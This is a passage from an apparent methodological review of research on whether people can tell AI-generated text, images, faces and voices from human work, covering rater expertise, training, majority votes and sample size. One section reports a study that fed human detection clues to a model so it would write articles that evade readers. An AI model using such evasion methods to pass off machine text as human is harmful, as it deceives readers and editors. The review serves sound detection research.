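Overall accuracy was 19%, compared with 20% for guessing. With 150 judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 26%, so the study could have missed a modest ability. The scoring was also strict, since mistaking light editing for heavy editing earned no more credit than mistaking it for fully machine-written text.

The raters judged 13 of the 30 original texts to be entirely machine-written, but only 3 of the 30 fully machine-written texts. They judged 10 of the fully machine-written texts to be entirely human-written, compared with 5 of the originals. This pattern resembles the reversal in the poetry and translation studies, but it is weak evidence at most because there were only five raters, all specialists in medical simulation.

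The correct answer for an edited text depends on what the researcher wants to know. Cheng and colleagues defined it by the instructions they gave ChatGPT. But ChatGPT may edit heavily even when told to edit lightly, so two texts in the same category may differ greatly in how much it changed. Researchers could instead measure the share of words that came from the machine and ask raters to estimate it. ZeroGPT's scores seem to depend on the wording, since they rise sharply when the machine starts writing the sentences and barely change when it also supplies the ideas. A journal editor who cares about the origin of the ideas would need to separate human from machine texts at a different point.

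How a study labels items that combine a person's ideas with a machine's wording can change its measured accuracy, even if raters give the same answers. A rater who says that a person wrote the bullet-point version is right about the ideas but wrong about the wording. The same problem affects the AI-altered LinkedIn posts in the earlier study. Readers missed most of them, but some readers may have correctly recognized that a person was behind the post.

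In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants correctly classified 49% of video clips with synthetic pictures and sound, but only 43.4% of clips that combined synthetic pictures with a real voice. The researchers counted both kinds as synthetic, so a viewer who trusted a clip of the second kind because its voice was real was marked wrong despite being right about the voice. Asking about the picture and the sound separately would avoid counting this as a complete failure.

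In one recent experiment, most of the comparisons had no correct answer. Tabach (2026, *Can Humans Detect AI?*) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work and gave them all access to a chatbot. He warned some writers that an AI detection tool would analyze their submissions. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which text in each pair was "written by a human". The judges did not know that both writers had access to AI.

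Judges chose the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time in 1,999 comparisons. This figure measures whether the warning made texts seem more human, not how accurately judges identified human writing, because most writers in both groups had pasted in the chatbot's text almost word for word. Tabach concludes that the warning did make texts seem more human, although the two groups' texts did not differ clearly in vocabulary, sentence length or any other feature he measured.

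The evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the number of comparisons. All the comparisons involved the same 41 texts, and one warned writer had never used the chatbot. Judges picked that writer's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time, which suggests that they could recognize unaided writing. Without this writer, the figure for warned texts falls to 52.1%. If the two texts appeared about as often as the others, the 95% interval for that figure just includes 50%, even when every comparison is treated as independent.

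The experiment still matters to anyone who collects human texts, because it shows that writers' beliefs about detection can change how they write and how much of the text is their own. Several of the warned writers gave up the chatbot entirely, which no unwarned writer did, and the rest of the warned writers tended to spend longer with it. Asking writers afterwards what the machine contributed is a weak check, but chat logs, which Tabach kept, do show it.

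### What to record about the items

Another team can draw a comparable set only if it knows how the first team arrived at its items.

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Generator | Exact version, settings and date of use |
| Prompts | Full wording, including examples, earlier turns of a conversation and later revisions |
| Selection | How many outputs the generator produced, how many the researchers kept, who chose them and by what rule |
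| Failures | How many outputs were refusals or unusable, and whether raters saw them |
| Human-made items | Source, date, evidence that a person made them, and what the writers knew about the study |
| Matching | Topic, length, format and subject of both sets, with averages and spread |
| Mixed items | What the person and the machine each contributed, and which answer counts as correct |
| Later exclusions | Which items the researchers dropped after seeing the results, and accuracy with and without them |

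Studies should describe model settings in more detail than they usually do. Williams and colleagues list the values that controlled how varied each model's wording could be, and note that they ran several models in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy on complex tasks. The full versions, which have the same names, might produce different texts. Companies can also update an online model without renaming it, so it helps to report when the model was used, as Cheng and colleagues did by giving the month they used ChatGPT-4o.

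Even good notes cannot replace the items themselves. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could repeat their Turing test with it, and a description of the prompts is not enough to repeat the test without the model. Kamali and colleagues published their images along with every response, so other researchers can show the same pictures to new people or recalculate accuracy for portraits alone, for a single generator or without the 90% cutoff.

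## Choosing the raters

In Högemann and colleagues' image study, differences between people accounted for less than 1% of the variation in whether answers were correct, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most about five percentage points in people's true accuracy. Yet a few studies report raters who get nearly everything right, and usually describe them as experts. "Expert" can mean four different things, and evidence that one kind of expertise helps does not show that the others do.

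| Kind of expertise | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Training or work in the field that the items are about | Surgeons who judge papers on surgery |
| Frequent use of AI | Long exposure to what AI systems produce | Copyeditors who revise chatbot drafts |
| Perceptual skill | An unusual ability to tell similar faces or objects apart | People who rarely forget a face |
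| Training for the task | Instruction or practice in spotting fakes | Volunteers who have seen typical flaws in AI-made faces |

Nearly all the evidence concerns provenance judgments, so it doesn't show who would be good at labeling deception by an AI system.

### People who write with AI

The best results for text come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge 300 English nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. Language models wrote the other half, each from the title, subtitle and approximate length of one of the human articles. For each article, the freelancers gave a verdict, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They judged 8 to 12 articles an hour and received no feedback on their errors.

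Five raters who often used language models for writing judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Four others, who had never used language models or did not use them for writing, judged only the first 60. On those 60, the frequent users recognized 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones (a d′ of about 3.3). The other four recognized 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%, which is close to guessing. They were still confident, with an average confidence rating of 4.0, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

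Three of the four unsuccessful raters also worked with text, for instance as a writer or copywriter. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used chatbots every day. Neither professional writing nor daily use of AI was enough for these raters to succeed, but four people are too few to support a general rule.

Russell and colleagues then made the task harder. For one batch of articles, GPT-4o paraphrased its own text sentence by sentence. For another, the researchers paid the five raters to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would evade a detector using the guidebook. They called this "humanization". The averages below come from the published results for each rater.

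| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Range of individual hit rates | Average false-alarm rate | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 87% to 97% | 3.3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 80% to 100% | 10.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 87% to 100% | 4.0% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 17% to 100% | 3.3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, humanized | 74.0% | 0% to 100% | 7.3% | 0 |

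Paraphrasing made no difference. The lower averages for o1-pro are almost entirely due to one rater, a copyeditor known as Annotator 3, who took contractions and slang, both of which the model used freely, as signs of a human author. Annotator 3 recognized 17% of the model's ordinary articles and none of the humanized ones, while the other four raters averaged 95% on the ordinary articles and 92.5% on the humanized ones.

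The five raters cited vocabulary most often as a clue, in 53% of their explanations. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure, including lists of exactly three things, came next (36%), followed by grammar (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). In quotations, for example, they noticed that every expert in an AI article spoke in the same way. Only one rater noticed that about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah.

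The unsuccessful raters looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models tended to use. The unsuccessful raters also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human-written articles contained more errors.

### How the selection affects the estimate

The five successful raters were selected through tests, so they are not a random sample of people who write with AI. Only one of the five people in a pilot study did well, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people who often used language models, had edited their output and had a professional background in writing or editing. These candidates first judged five articles that at most two of the pilot raters had classified correctly. Five candidates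 got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first 60 articles, where the pass mark was 90%. Four passed and joined the successful pilot rater.

Six of the ten candidates with the right background failed the screening. Some of them may have been good at the task, because the five screening articles were unusually hard. But the study can't show how accurate frequent users are on average, despite its title. Russell and colleagues say they aimed to find the upper limit of human performance, and the results are better evidence of that.

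The selection also inflates the figures for the first batch, since raters had to score at least 90% on it to join the panel. The other 240 articles are a fairer test. On those, the five raters individually averaged an 85.5% hit rate and a 6% false-alarm rate, or about 90% accuracy, so their success was not just luck in the screening.

All the models in the study date from 2024. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) covers much newer models, but it tests the models, not people, as judges of authorship. It is therefore uncertain whether frequent users can still recognize AI prose as reliably. Annotator 3's results show that a rater's rules can work on one model and fail on a later one with a different style.

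Frequent use also seems to help less with images. According to Ramos's summary of the study by Högemann and colleagues, people who used AI tools were not significantly better at recognizing AI-generated images. One possible reason is that editors read AI drafts closely and know where they came from, so they get practice that casual users of image generators don't.

### Specialists in the subject

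Ramos's review includes many panels of professionals who judged material from their own field. Most did only slightly better than chance.

| Raters | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full-length papers in their specialty | 54% accuracy |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Applicants' personal statements | 56% accuracy |
| 21 security professionals | Phishing material in several media | 57% accuracy |
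| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts in the style of German theses | 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts recognized |
| 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | Advice in reply to readers' questions | No significant discrimination |
| 5 medical professionals | Radiology reports on spinal scans | 78% accuracy |

Subject knowledge helps a rater notice mistakes about the subject, but a competent AI-written paper may not contain any. Subject knowledge can even mislead a rater. In several of these studies, evaluators often thought the AI-generated documents were both human-written and better written. A specialist who recognizes good work and assumes a person wrote it will make the same mistake as the language instructors who credited the best translations to students.

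The radiology reports may be an exception. The researchers found that some AI reports were indistinguishable from human ones, "particularly for non-specialized readers", which suggests specialists had an advantage. But the study had only five raters, so one person could easily account for the difference.

Specialists also did well in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 20 questions that viewers had posted on a Brazilian YouTube channel about eye disease and collected eight answers to each, four from chatbots and four from humans, including the doctor who ran the channel. Two other retina specialists then judged all 160 answers. They correctly identified 96.3% of the human answers and 70% of the AI answers, for an overall accuracy of 83.1%. If correctly identifying an AI answer counts as a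 hit, the hit rate was 70%, the false-alarm rate was about 4% and d′ was 2.3.

Length was an obvious clue. The human answers had a median length of 47 words, while the four chatbots' medians ranged from 97.5 to 239.5, despite the prompt's instruction to keep answers short.

| Chatbot | Median length in words | AI answers recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ConsensusGPT | 239.5 | 90% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 154.5 | 72.5% |
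| Gemini | 97.5 | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 | 194.5 | 55% |

Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's answers were the second longest and the hardest to recognize. Some answers had other giveaways that raters could spot without knowing about the retina. One of Gemini's ended by advising the doctor on how to guide the patient, and one from ConsensusGPT cited a scientific paper by author and year. One human answer asked the viewer to share the channel's videos and signed off with a hug.

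Bulla and colleagues had no lay readers judge the same answers, so the 83.1% can't be credited to medical training. The surgeons in Ramos's review judged papers, whose conventions leave little room for affectionate or chatty language. Differences in the items could explain the gap between the two studies even if the two groups of doctors were equally skilled. Length offered no comparable clue in the study by Russell and colleagues, where human articles in the first batch averaged 653 words and AI articles 625.

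It could also matter that the frequent users spent five minutes or more on each article and had passed a test, while specialists usually join a panel because of their job. Ramos's summary omits how much the professionals used AI, so averaging may have hidden the results of skilled raters on some panels. Giving the same items to specialists, frequent users and lay readers would separate the effect of subject knowledge from that of familiarity with AI.

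### Panels of two

The highest figures in Ramos's review come from very small panels. In a study by Goodman and colleagues (2025), two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Their agreement was also very high, with a kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

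The kappa adds almost no information beyond the accuracies, because any two raters this accurate must agree closely. Suppose that half the statements were AI-generated, so that chance agreement was about 50%. If one rater was wrong on 3% of statements and the other on a different 1%, they agreed on 96%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.92, which is the published figure. If the second rater had been wrong only on statements that the first also got wrong, kappa would have been 0.96.

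Raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Two raters who both believed that polished statements came from people would agree on nearly every statement and could still misjudge most of them.

The larger problem is that two people can't represent everyone who reads applications. If two randomly chosen raters are both excellent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all application readers who are excellent runs from 16% to 100%. Having the two judge more statements would measure their own accuracy more precisely but wouldn't narrow that interval. The 17 medical school readers in the table above also judged personal statements and were right only 56% of the time. Eight faculty members and fellows in spine surgery couldn't distinguish AI-written statements from human ones either.

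Holyoak's two poets provide even less information, because they compared only one pair of poems. They may have succeeded because they were skilled or because the machine poem was unusually weak.

### Perceptual skill

Some researchers have looked for good raters among super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, required scores at least two standard deviations above average on at least three face tests. Other researchers use different criteria, and *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to identify them.

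Participants saw 80 photographs and 80 faces from the generator StyleGAN3, one at a time, and had up to ten seconds to call each "real" or "not real". Super-recognizers correctly called 41% of the AI faces "not real", compared with 31% for ordinary participants recruited online. After about five minutes of training, a separate group of super-recognizers identified 64%, and a separate group of ordinary participants identified 51%.

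The next table adds the average d′ and an estimate of overall accuracy based on d′ and response bias. The last column shows how accurate new participants were in a second experiment, where Gray and colleagues asked them to pick the AI face from a pair.

| Group | Hit rate on AI faces | d′ | Estimated accuracy on single faces | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 41% | 42% |
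| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 50% | 54% |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 49% | 48% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% | 64% |

Untrained super-recognizers performed at chance. They did better than untrained ordinary participants only because the ordinary participants performed below chance, judging AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. Trained ordinary participants flagged 51% of the AI faces, but they also flagged about half of the real ones, so they showed no ability to detect fakes either.

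Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, compared 36 super-recognizers with 89 motivated volunteers whose face recognition was above average. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that the super-recognizers classified 57.3% of the 200 faces correctly and the volunteers 50.7%. Because these are accuracies, the 57.3% should be compared with the estimated 50% accuracy of Gray and colleagues' super-recognizers, not with their 41%. Gray and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to their newer generator, since Dunn and colleagues used StyleGAN2.

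The choice of comparison group also matters. Dunn and colleagues reported that super-recognizers beat the motivated volunteers by 7% but a typical sample by 15%. Some ordinary participants outperformed super-recognizers, according to UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026).

Dunn and colleagues also identified a clue that may explain the advantage. AI faces tend to have unusually average proportions, and super-recognizers were more likely to call such faces artificial. The other volunteers did not use this clue, and many relied instead on apparent age, assuming that older-looking faces were real.

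Face recognition may not be the most important skill, though. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026) tested how well people detected AI faces and how well they distinguished similar objects. Some people were better than others at detecting AI faces, and Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that their performance remained stable when they took the test again. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*, object recognition predicted success better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did.

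Object recognition's advantage over face recognition in predicting the AI face score depends heavily on which participants the researchers include. In the first study's main analysis of 250 people who had passed every attention check, a one standard deviation difference in object recognition predicted a difference of 0.49 in the score, compared with −0.01 for face recognition. When Chow and colleagues instead analyzed the first 250 participants, 32 of whom had missed at least one check, the figures were 0.17 for object recognition and 0.16 for face recognition. The two abilities were closely correlated (0.81 in the main analysis), which makes it hard to separate their effects.

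There is firmer evidence that object recognition predicts accuracy better than intelligence does. In the second study, object recognition had a coefficient of 0.40, or 0.36 with careless participants included, while intelligence had a coefficient of about zero. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, again found that object recognition predicted accuracy, this time with faces from GPT-4o and poor-quality webcam photographs. But the second study's model explained only 14% to 16% of the differences in accuracy, so anyone who needs good raters should test them on AI faces directly.

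Skill at detecting synthetic faces may not extend to other media. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. They found no evidence that people who were better at judging faces were also better at judging voices. Forty items per medium is a rather short test of individual ability, so the study could have missed a modest link, and Ivory and colleagues acknowledge that their design may explain the result. Gray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognizers were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos.

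### Training for the task

For training, participants in Gray and colleagues' experiments saw six AI faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and a caption pointed out each flaw. They then judged ten practice faces with feedback and saw the flawed examples again.

Training raised the hit rate by 23 points among super-recognizers and 20 points among ordinary participants, but roughly half of each increase came from a greater willingness to answer "not real". Both groups favoured "real" before training, and neither favoured either answer afterwards. Under the bell-curve model, the super-recognizers' hit rate would have risen by about 13 points if only their threshold had changed, so the remaining 10 points or so reflect better discrimination.

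Trained participants also took nearly twice as long over each face, so the captions may have helped partly by making people look more carefully. The trained and untrained participants were different people. Gray and colleagues excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers for failing attention checks but only 7 of 83 trained ones, which suggests that the groups differed in more than training.

Teaching people to look for flaws works only if the fakes contain them. Gray and colleagues describe two studies of morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces. Training helped when the images had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when the researchers had removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin. In another study they cite, accuracy was around 60% after each of three kinds of training for AI faces and 51% without training, but the differences were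 not statistically significant.

Feedback can also improve judgments of text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) randomly assigned people to learn the answer either after each text or only at the end. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The others made the most errors when they felt most confident. Confidence is therefore a poor way to choose among untrained raters. The four confident but unsuccessful raters in Russell and colleagues' study are another example.

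### When a majority vote helps

Combining several judgments can make a panel much more accurate than its members, provided that they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Now suppose raters share some errors because certain items mislead most of them. Each rater has an 80% chance of being right on 80 of 100 items, but only a 30% chance on the other 20. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a vote helps less.

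| Number of raters voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with 20 misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

Adding raters can't raise accuracy above 80% in the last column, because the majority becomes more reliably wrong about the 20 misleading items. If raters are below chance in general, voting makes the result worse. Five independent raters who were each right 42% of the time, like Gray and colleagues' untrained participants on pairs, would reach the right majority verdict only 35% of the time.

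The same arithmetic helps explain a result from Dunn and colleagues' study. Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognizers significantly improved accuracy, while combining those of the other volunteers did not. If errors were independent and a coin toss settled ties, eight raters who were each 57.3% accurate would together reach about 66%. Eight who were each 50.7% accurate would reach only about 52%, so combining their answers would help little even with independent errors.

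The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study show how well a majority vote can work when raters differ. Annotator 3 missed all 30 humanized articles, so the panel could recognize one only if at least three of the other four raters did. Those four made nine misses in total, but no two on the same article, so the majority was right about all 30. The raters looked for different things, including overused words, unnatural quotations and the flow of the argument. If a second rater had shared Annotator 3's trust in contractions and slang, a miss by any of the other three would have made the majority wrong about that article.

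Raters should record their own judgments before discussing them. *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* tested whether people could match photographs of real faces, and found that pairs who conferred did no better than the average of two separate judgments.

 

In *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (2018), averages of eight separate judgments were nearly perfect. However, the task was to tell whether two real photographs show the same person, which is easier than spotting a modern AI face.

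A panel's accuracy should not be used as an estimate of its members' accuracy. Across all 300 articles, the five frequent users were individually right about 91% of the time, while their majority vote was right 99.7% of the time. The 91% figure is the relevant one for an editor who reads a submission alone. The majority vote produced no false alarms on the 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%. At that rate, if only 1% of submissions were AI-written, about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

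### Screening raters

A study of how often the public falls for fakes needs ordinary people, and screening them for skill would defeat its purpose. Screening makes sense when researchers need accurate labels, but a short test lets many guessers through. A guesser has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, the pass mark in Russell and colleagues' first test. About 6% of guessers would pass a 20-item test with a pass mark of 70%, and almost none would get 54 out of 60 right.

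Researchers should measure the chosen raters' accuracy on new items, because passing scores on the screening test are partly luck. They should also report how many candidates failed, so that readers can tell a typical group from a selected one. A good panel is fairly expensive. Russell and colleagues paid about $865 per rater for 300 articles, which is roughly $14 per article for all five verdicts.

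The screening items should match the study's medium and generator, and raters should be retested when the generator changes. Annotator 3 passed the first screening, on articles by GPT-4o, with 54 correct answers out of 60, but later recognized none of the humanized articles by o1-pro.

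## Deciding how many items and raters a study needs

A study with too few items or raters can get a very different result if it is repeated. In research on human lies, this seems to explain most of the extreme results. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, point to a plot in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of each study's accuracy against its number of judgments. Virtually every result more than a few points from the 54% average came from a study with relatively few judgments, and results seem to stabilize at about 4,000 judgments.

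Researchers usually report only the number of raters as the sample size, but the number of judgments also depends on how many statements each rater judges. Fifty people produce 50 judgments if they judge one statement each and 1,000 if they judge 20 each. One judgment per person is common because an interviewer who conducts a long interview usually conducts only one. According to Levine, Daiku and Masip, about 40% of the studies in one meta-analysis collected one judgment per person.

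### Simulated studies

Levine, Daiku and Masip used an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, for instance about their favorite vacation destination, and lied in half of their answers. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Accuracy averaged 55% and varied more across speakers, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, than across raters, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

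To simulate a study, the researchers drew raters and speakers at random, took one judgment by each rater of each speaker, and averaged the results. They repeated this 20,000 times for each combination of rater and speaker numbers. The table shows how much accuracy varied between simulated studies with 500 judgments each.

| Speakers | Raters | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.2 points |
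| 2 | 250 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 50 | 2.9 points |
| 25 | 20 | 2.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.8 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 points |

The top row understates the risk of using one speaker. Nobody had judged their own answers, so the program could not draw raters and speakers simultaneously. In half of the simulations, it drew the raters first and then drew a speaker separately for each rater, so a "one-speaker" study could include many speakers. If 500 raters all judged the same speaker, the standard deviation would be about 8 points.

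Levine, Daiku and Masip recommend at least 500 judgments and consider fewer than 200 clearly problematic. To keep accuracy within 10 points of the average, they suggest at least 20 speakers and 50 raters. They also advise against giving each rater only one item, because results did not stabilize even with 1,000 raters. But in those simulations, raters made a single judgment only in studies with nominally one speaker. If 1,000 raters each judged a different speaker, the result would be very stable. Results are unstable when a study has few judgments in total or few speakers.

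### Raters, speakers and messages

In a 2008 meta-analysis of individual differences, Bond and DePaulo found almost no difference in ability between raters. They estimated that the standard deviation was about seven times larger for speakers than for raters. The ratio in Levine, Daiku and Masip's data is less than three, but their figure for raters includes chance variation. Each rater made about 390 judgments, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in their scores. Without that variation, the standard deviation of true ability would be less than 2 points.

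*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports two further studies with the same result. In one, the raters heard a foreign language, which made the content harder to follow, but individual differences in their ability were negligible.

These findings seem to show that some people are better liars than others. However, in most studies it is impossible to tell whether a speaker is hard to read or just made a statement that was. Volz and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of speaker and statement in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, using more than 45,000 judgments. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each recorded two true and two false statements about people they liked or disliked, and almost 3,000 raters then watched 16 statements each (Young, 2023, *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*).

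Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, while differences between raters explained less than 0.01%. The data did not support the claim that accuracy depends on the speaker. Some speakers were slightly more believable than others whether or not they were lying, so raters judged their truths more accurately and their lies less accurately.

Most of the 21% comes from truth bias. Raters correctly judged about 71% of truths and 31% of lies, and whether a message was true explained 16.8% of the variance. That part adds no noise to a study's overall accuracy if the study uses fixed, equal numbers of lies and truths. The remaining 4% or so corresponds to a standard deviation in accuracy of about 10 percentage points among truths or among lies.

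Variation between messages could also explain part of the 8-point spread between speakers in the other experiment, where each speaker's score was an average over eight answers. If those answers varied as much as Volz and colleagues' messages, the choice of answers and luck alone would make the averages differ by about 4 points. The rest may come from real differences between the speakers, or the answers may have varied more than the messages did. Until researchers know which, using 20 messages from 20 speakers is safer than using 20 from two.

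Raters differ in how trusting they are. In Volz and colleagues' data, differences between raters accounted for 12% of the variance in whether a message was called a lie or a truth, and for 46% of the variance in confidence. A study that reports hit and false-alarm rates therefore needs more raters than one that reports only accuracy. Based on Levine, Daiku and Masip's figures, a study with four raters who each judged 250 speakers would estimate accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, but the share of statements called honest only to within about 9.

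### Calculating the margin of error

The uncertainty in a study's average accuracy has three sources:

variance of average accuracy = item variance / number of items + rater variance / number of raters + residual variance / number of judgments

The residual is whatever the difficulty of the item and the ability of the rater do not explain, such as a lucky guess. When accuracy is 55%, the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgment is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.2475. Standard deviations of 0.08 for items and 0.03 for raters account for 0.0064 and 0.0009 of this, which leaves a residual of 0.24. If 50 raters all judge the same 20 items, the variance is

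0.0064 / 20 + 0.0009 / 50 + 0.24 / 1,000 = 0.00058

The square root is 0.024, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 points.

The next table applies the formula to several designs. The last column uses standard deviations of 0.24 for items and 0.05 for raters, and a residual variance of 0.17. These values are based on Högemann and colleagues' image study, where items differed much more.

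| Design | Judgments | Margin for human lies | Margin for AI-generated images and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 raters, one different item each | 50 | 14 points | 13 points |
| 50 raters, the same 20 items | 1,000 | 5 points | 11 points |
| 20 raters, the same 50 items | 1,000 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 raters, one different item each | 1,000 | 3 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 raters, the same 4 items | 4,000 | 8 points | 24 points |

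The study with 4,000 judgments is less precise than the studies with 1,000 because its result depends on only four items. Adding another million raters would barely help. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2016) shows that the same limit applies to statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between two conditions. If the items are few and variable, power levels off below 100% however many people take part. The paper notes that the lie-detection studies in Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis averaged 80 participants but only 12 speakers.

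Raters can judge only so many items before they tire, but they don't all have to judge the same ones. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each have time for 15 responses. The study would use 15 items if everyone saw the same ones and 450 if everyone saw different ones. If 450 items are too many to produce, three groups of ten participants could each judge a different set of 15, for a total of 45 items without extra work for the participants.

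If every rater must judge every item and the total number of judgments is fixed, the formula gives the smallest margin when

number of items / number of raters = item variance / rater variance

This ratio is about 7 for human lies and 23 for the images. Most studies instead have more raters than items, probably because raters are easier to find.

Research on evaluating AI systems gives conflicting advice about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible comparisons than fewer responses on more items.

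The researchers may disagree because they were measuring different things. Where people legitimately disagree, for example about whether a remark is offensive, a study needs many raters to learn how opinion on each item divides. In a detection study, the correct answer is already known and researchers mostly want average accuracy, so a second judgment of the same item usually adds less information than a judgment of a new one.

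### Treating items as a sample

Researchers routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but often treat the items as if no others existed. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that a study needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ from one another. Only one item is relevant when studying whether people recognize a particular viral deepfake, but a study that draws conclusions about deepfakes in general has to account for how its results might have differed with other deepfakes.

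The usual shortcut is to calculate each rater's percentage correct and compare the percentages with a t-test, a standard test for differences between averages. This accounts for variation between raters but ignores variation between items. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring either source can seriously bias the results, and recommends a mixed model, which estimates both together. For a study of fakes, such a model could be

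z(probability of answering "fake") = a + b × x + rater effect + item effect

where x is ½ for a fake and −½ for a genuine item. The coefficient b is then d′, and a is the response-bias index c with its sign reversed. The rater effect is positive for someone who is generally suspicious, and the item effect is positive for an item that looks fake to most people. Instead of treating each effect as a separate fixed quantity, the model assumes that the rater effects come from one bell curve and the item effects from another, and it estimates the width of both. These are called random effects. The wider the curve for items, the more uncertain the estimate of d′ from a small set of items. A fuller version would also let b vary between raters, since some may be better at telling fakes from genuine items.

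*A tutorial for deception detection analysis* recommends this combination of signal detection theory and mixed models. It calls differences between raters and between speakers a main source of spurious findings in deception research. However, the model cannot correct for a biased selection of items. If researchers kept only the most convincing outputs, its estimates generalize only to outputs selected in the same way.

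How much the items matter also depends on what the study compares. If warned and unwarned raters judge the same clips, a hard clip lowers both groups' scores, so its effect on the difference between them mostly cancels out. If the study compares two generators, each has its own clips, so an unusually convincing clip affects only one generator's scores.

*Synthetic Realities* (2026) had 87 people judge 36 video clips and used logistic regression to test whether accuracy depended on the generation technique and the theme. The study had 3,132 judgments but only 18 AI-generated clips, divided among three techniques and three themes, an average of two clips per combination. If one of two clips fools an extra 30% of viewers, accuracy for that combination falls by 15 points. In a regression without random effects for clips, this drop could easily look like an effect of the technique.

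*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The researchers redrew individual rows, keeping the numbers of AI and human targets fixed. This treats each row as independent, even if several come from the same rater or concern the same target. Redrawing whole raters and whole targets would preserve those links.

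Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such links in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used existing ratings of safety and toxicity to simulate comparisons between a good AI model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when they ignored who gave which rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it. For social media comments that the same people had rated in batches of 20, they needed 500 ratings to detect a difference in accuracy when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they accounted for them.

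### The intervals in Ramos's review

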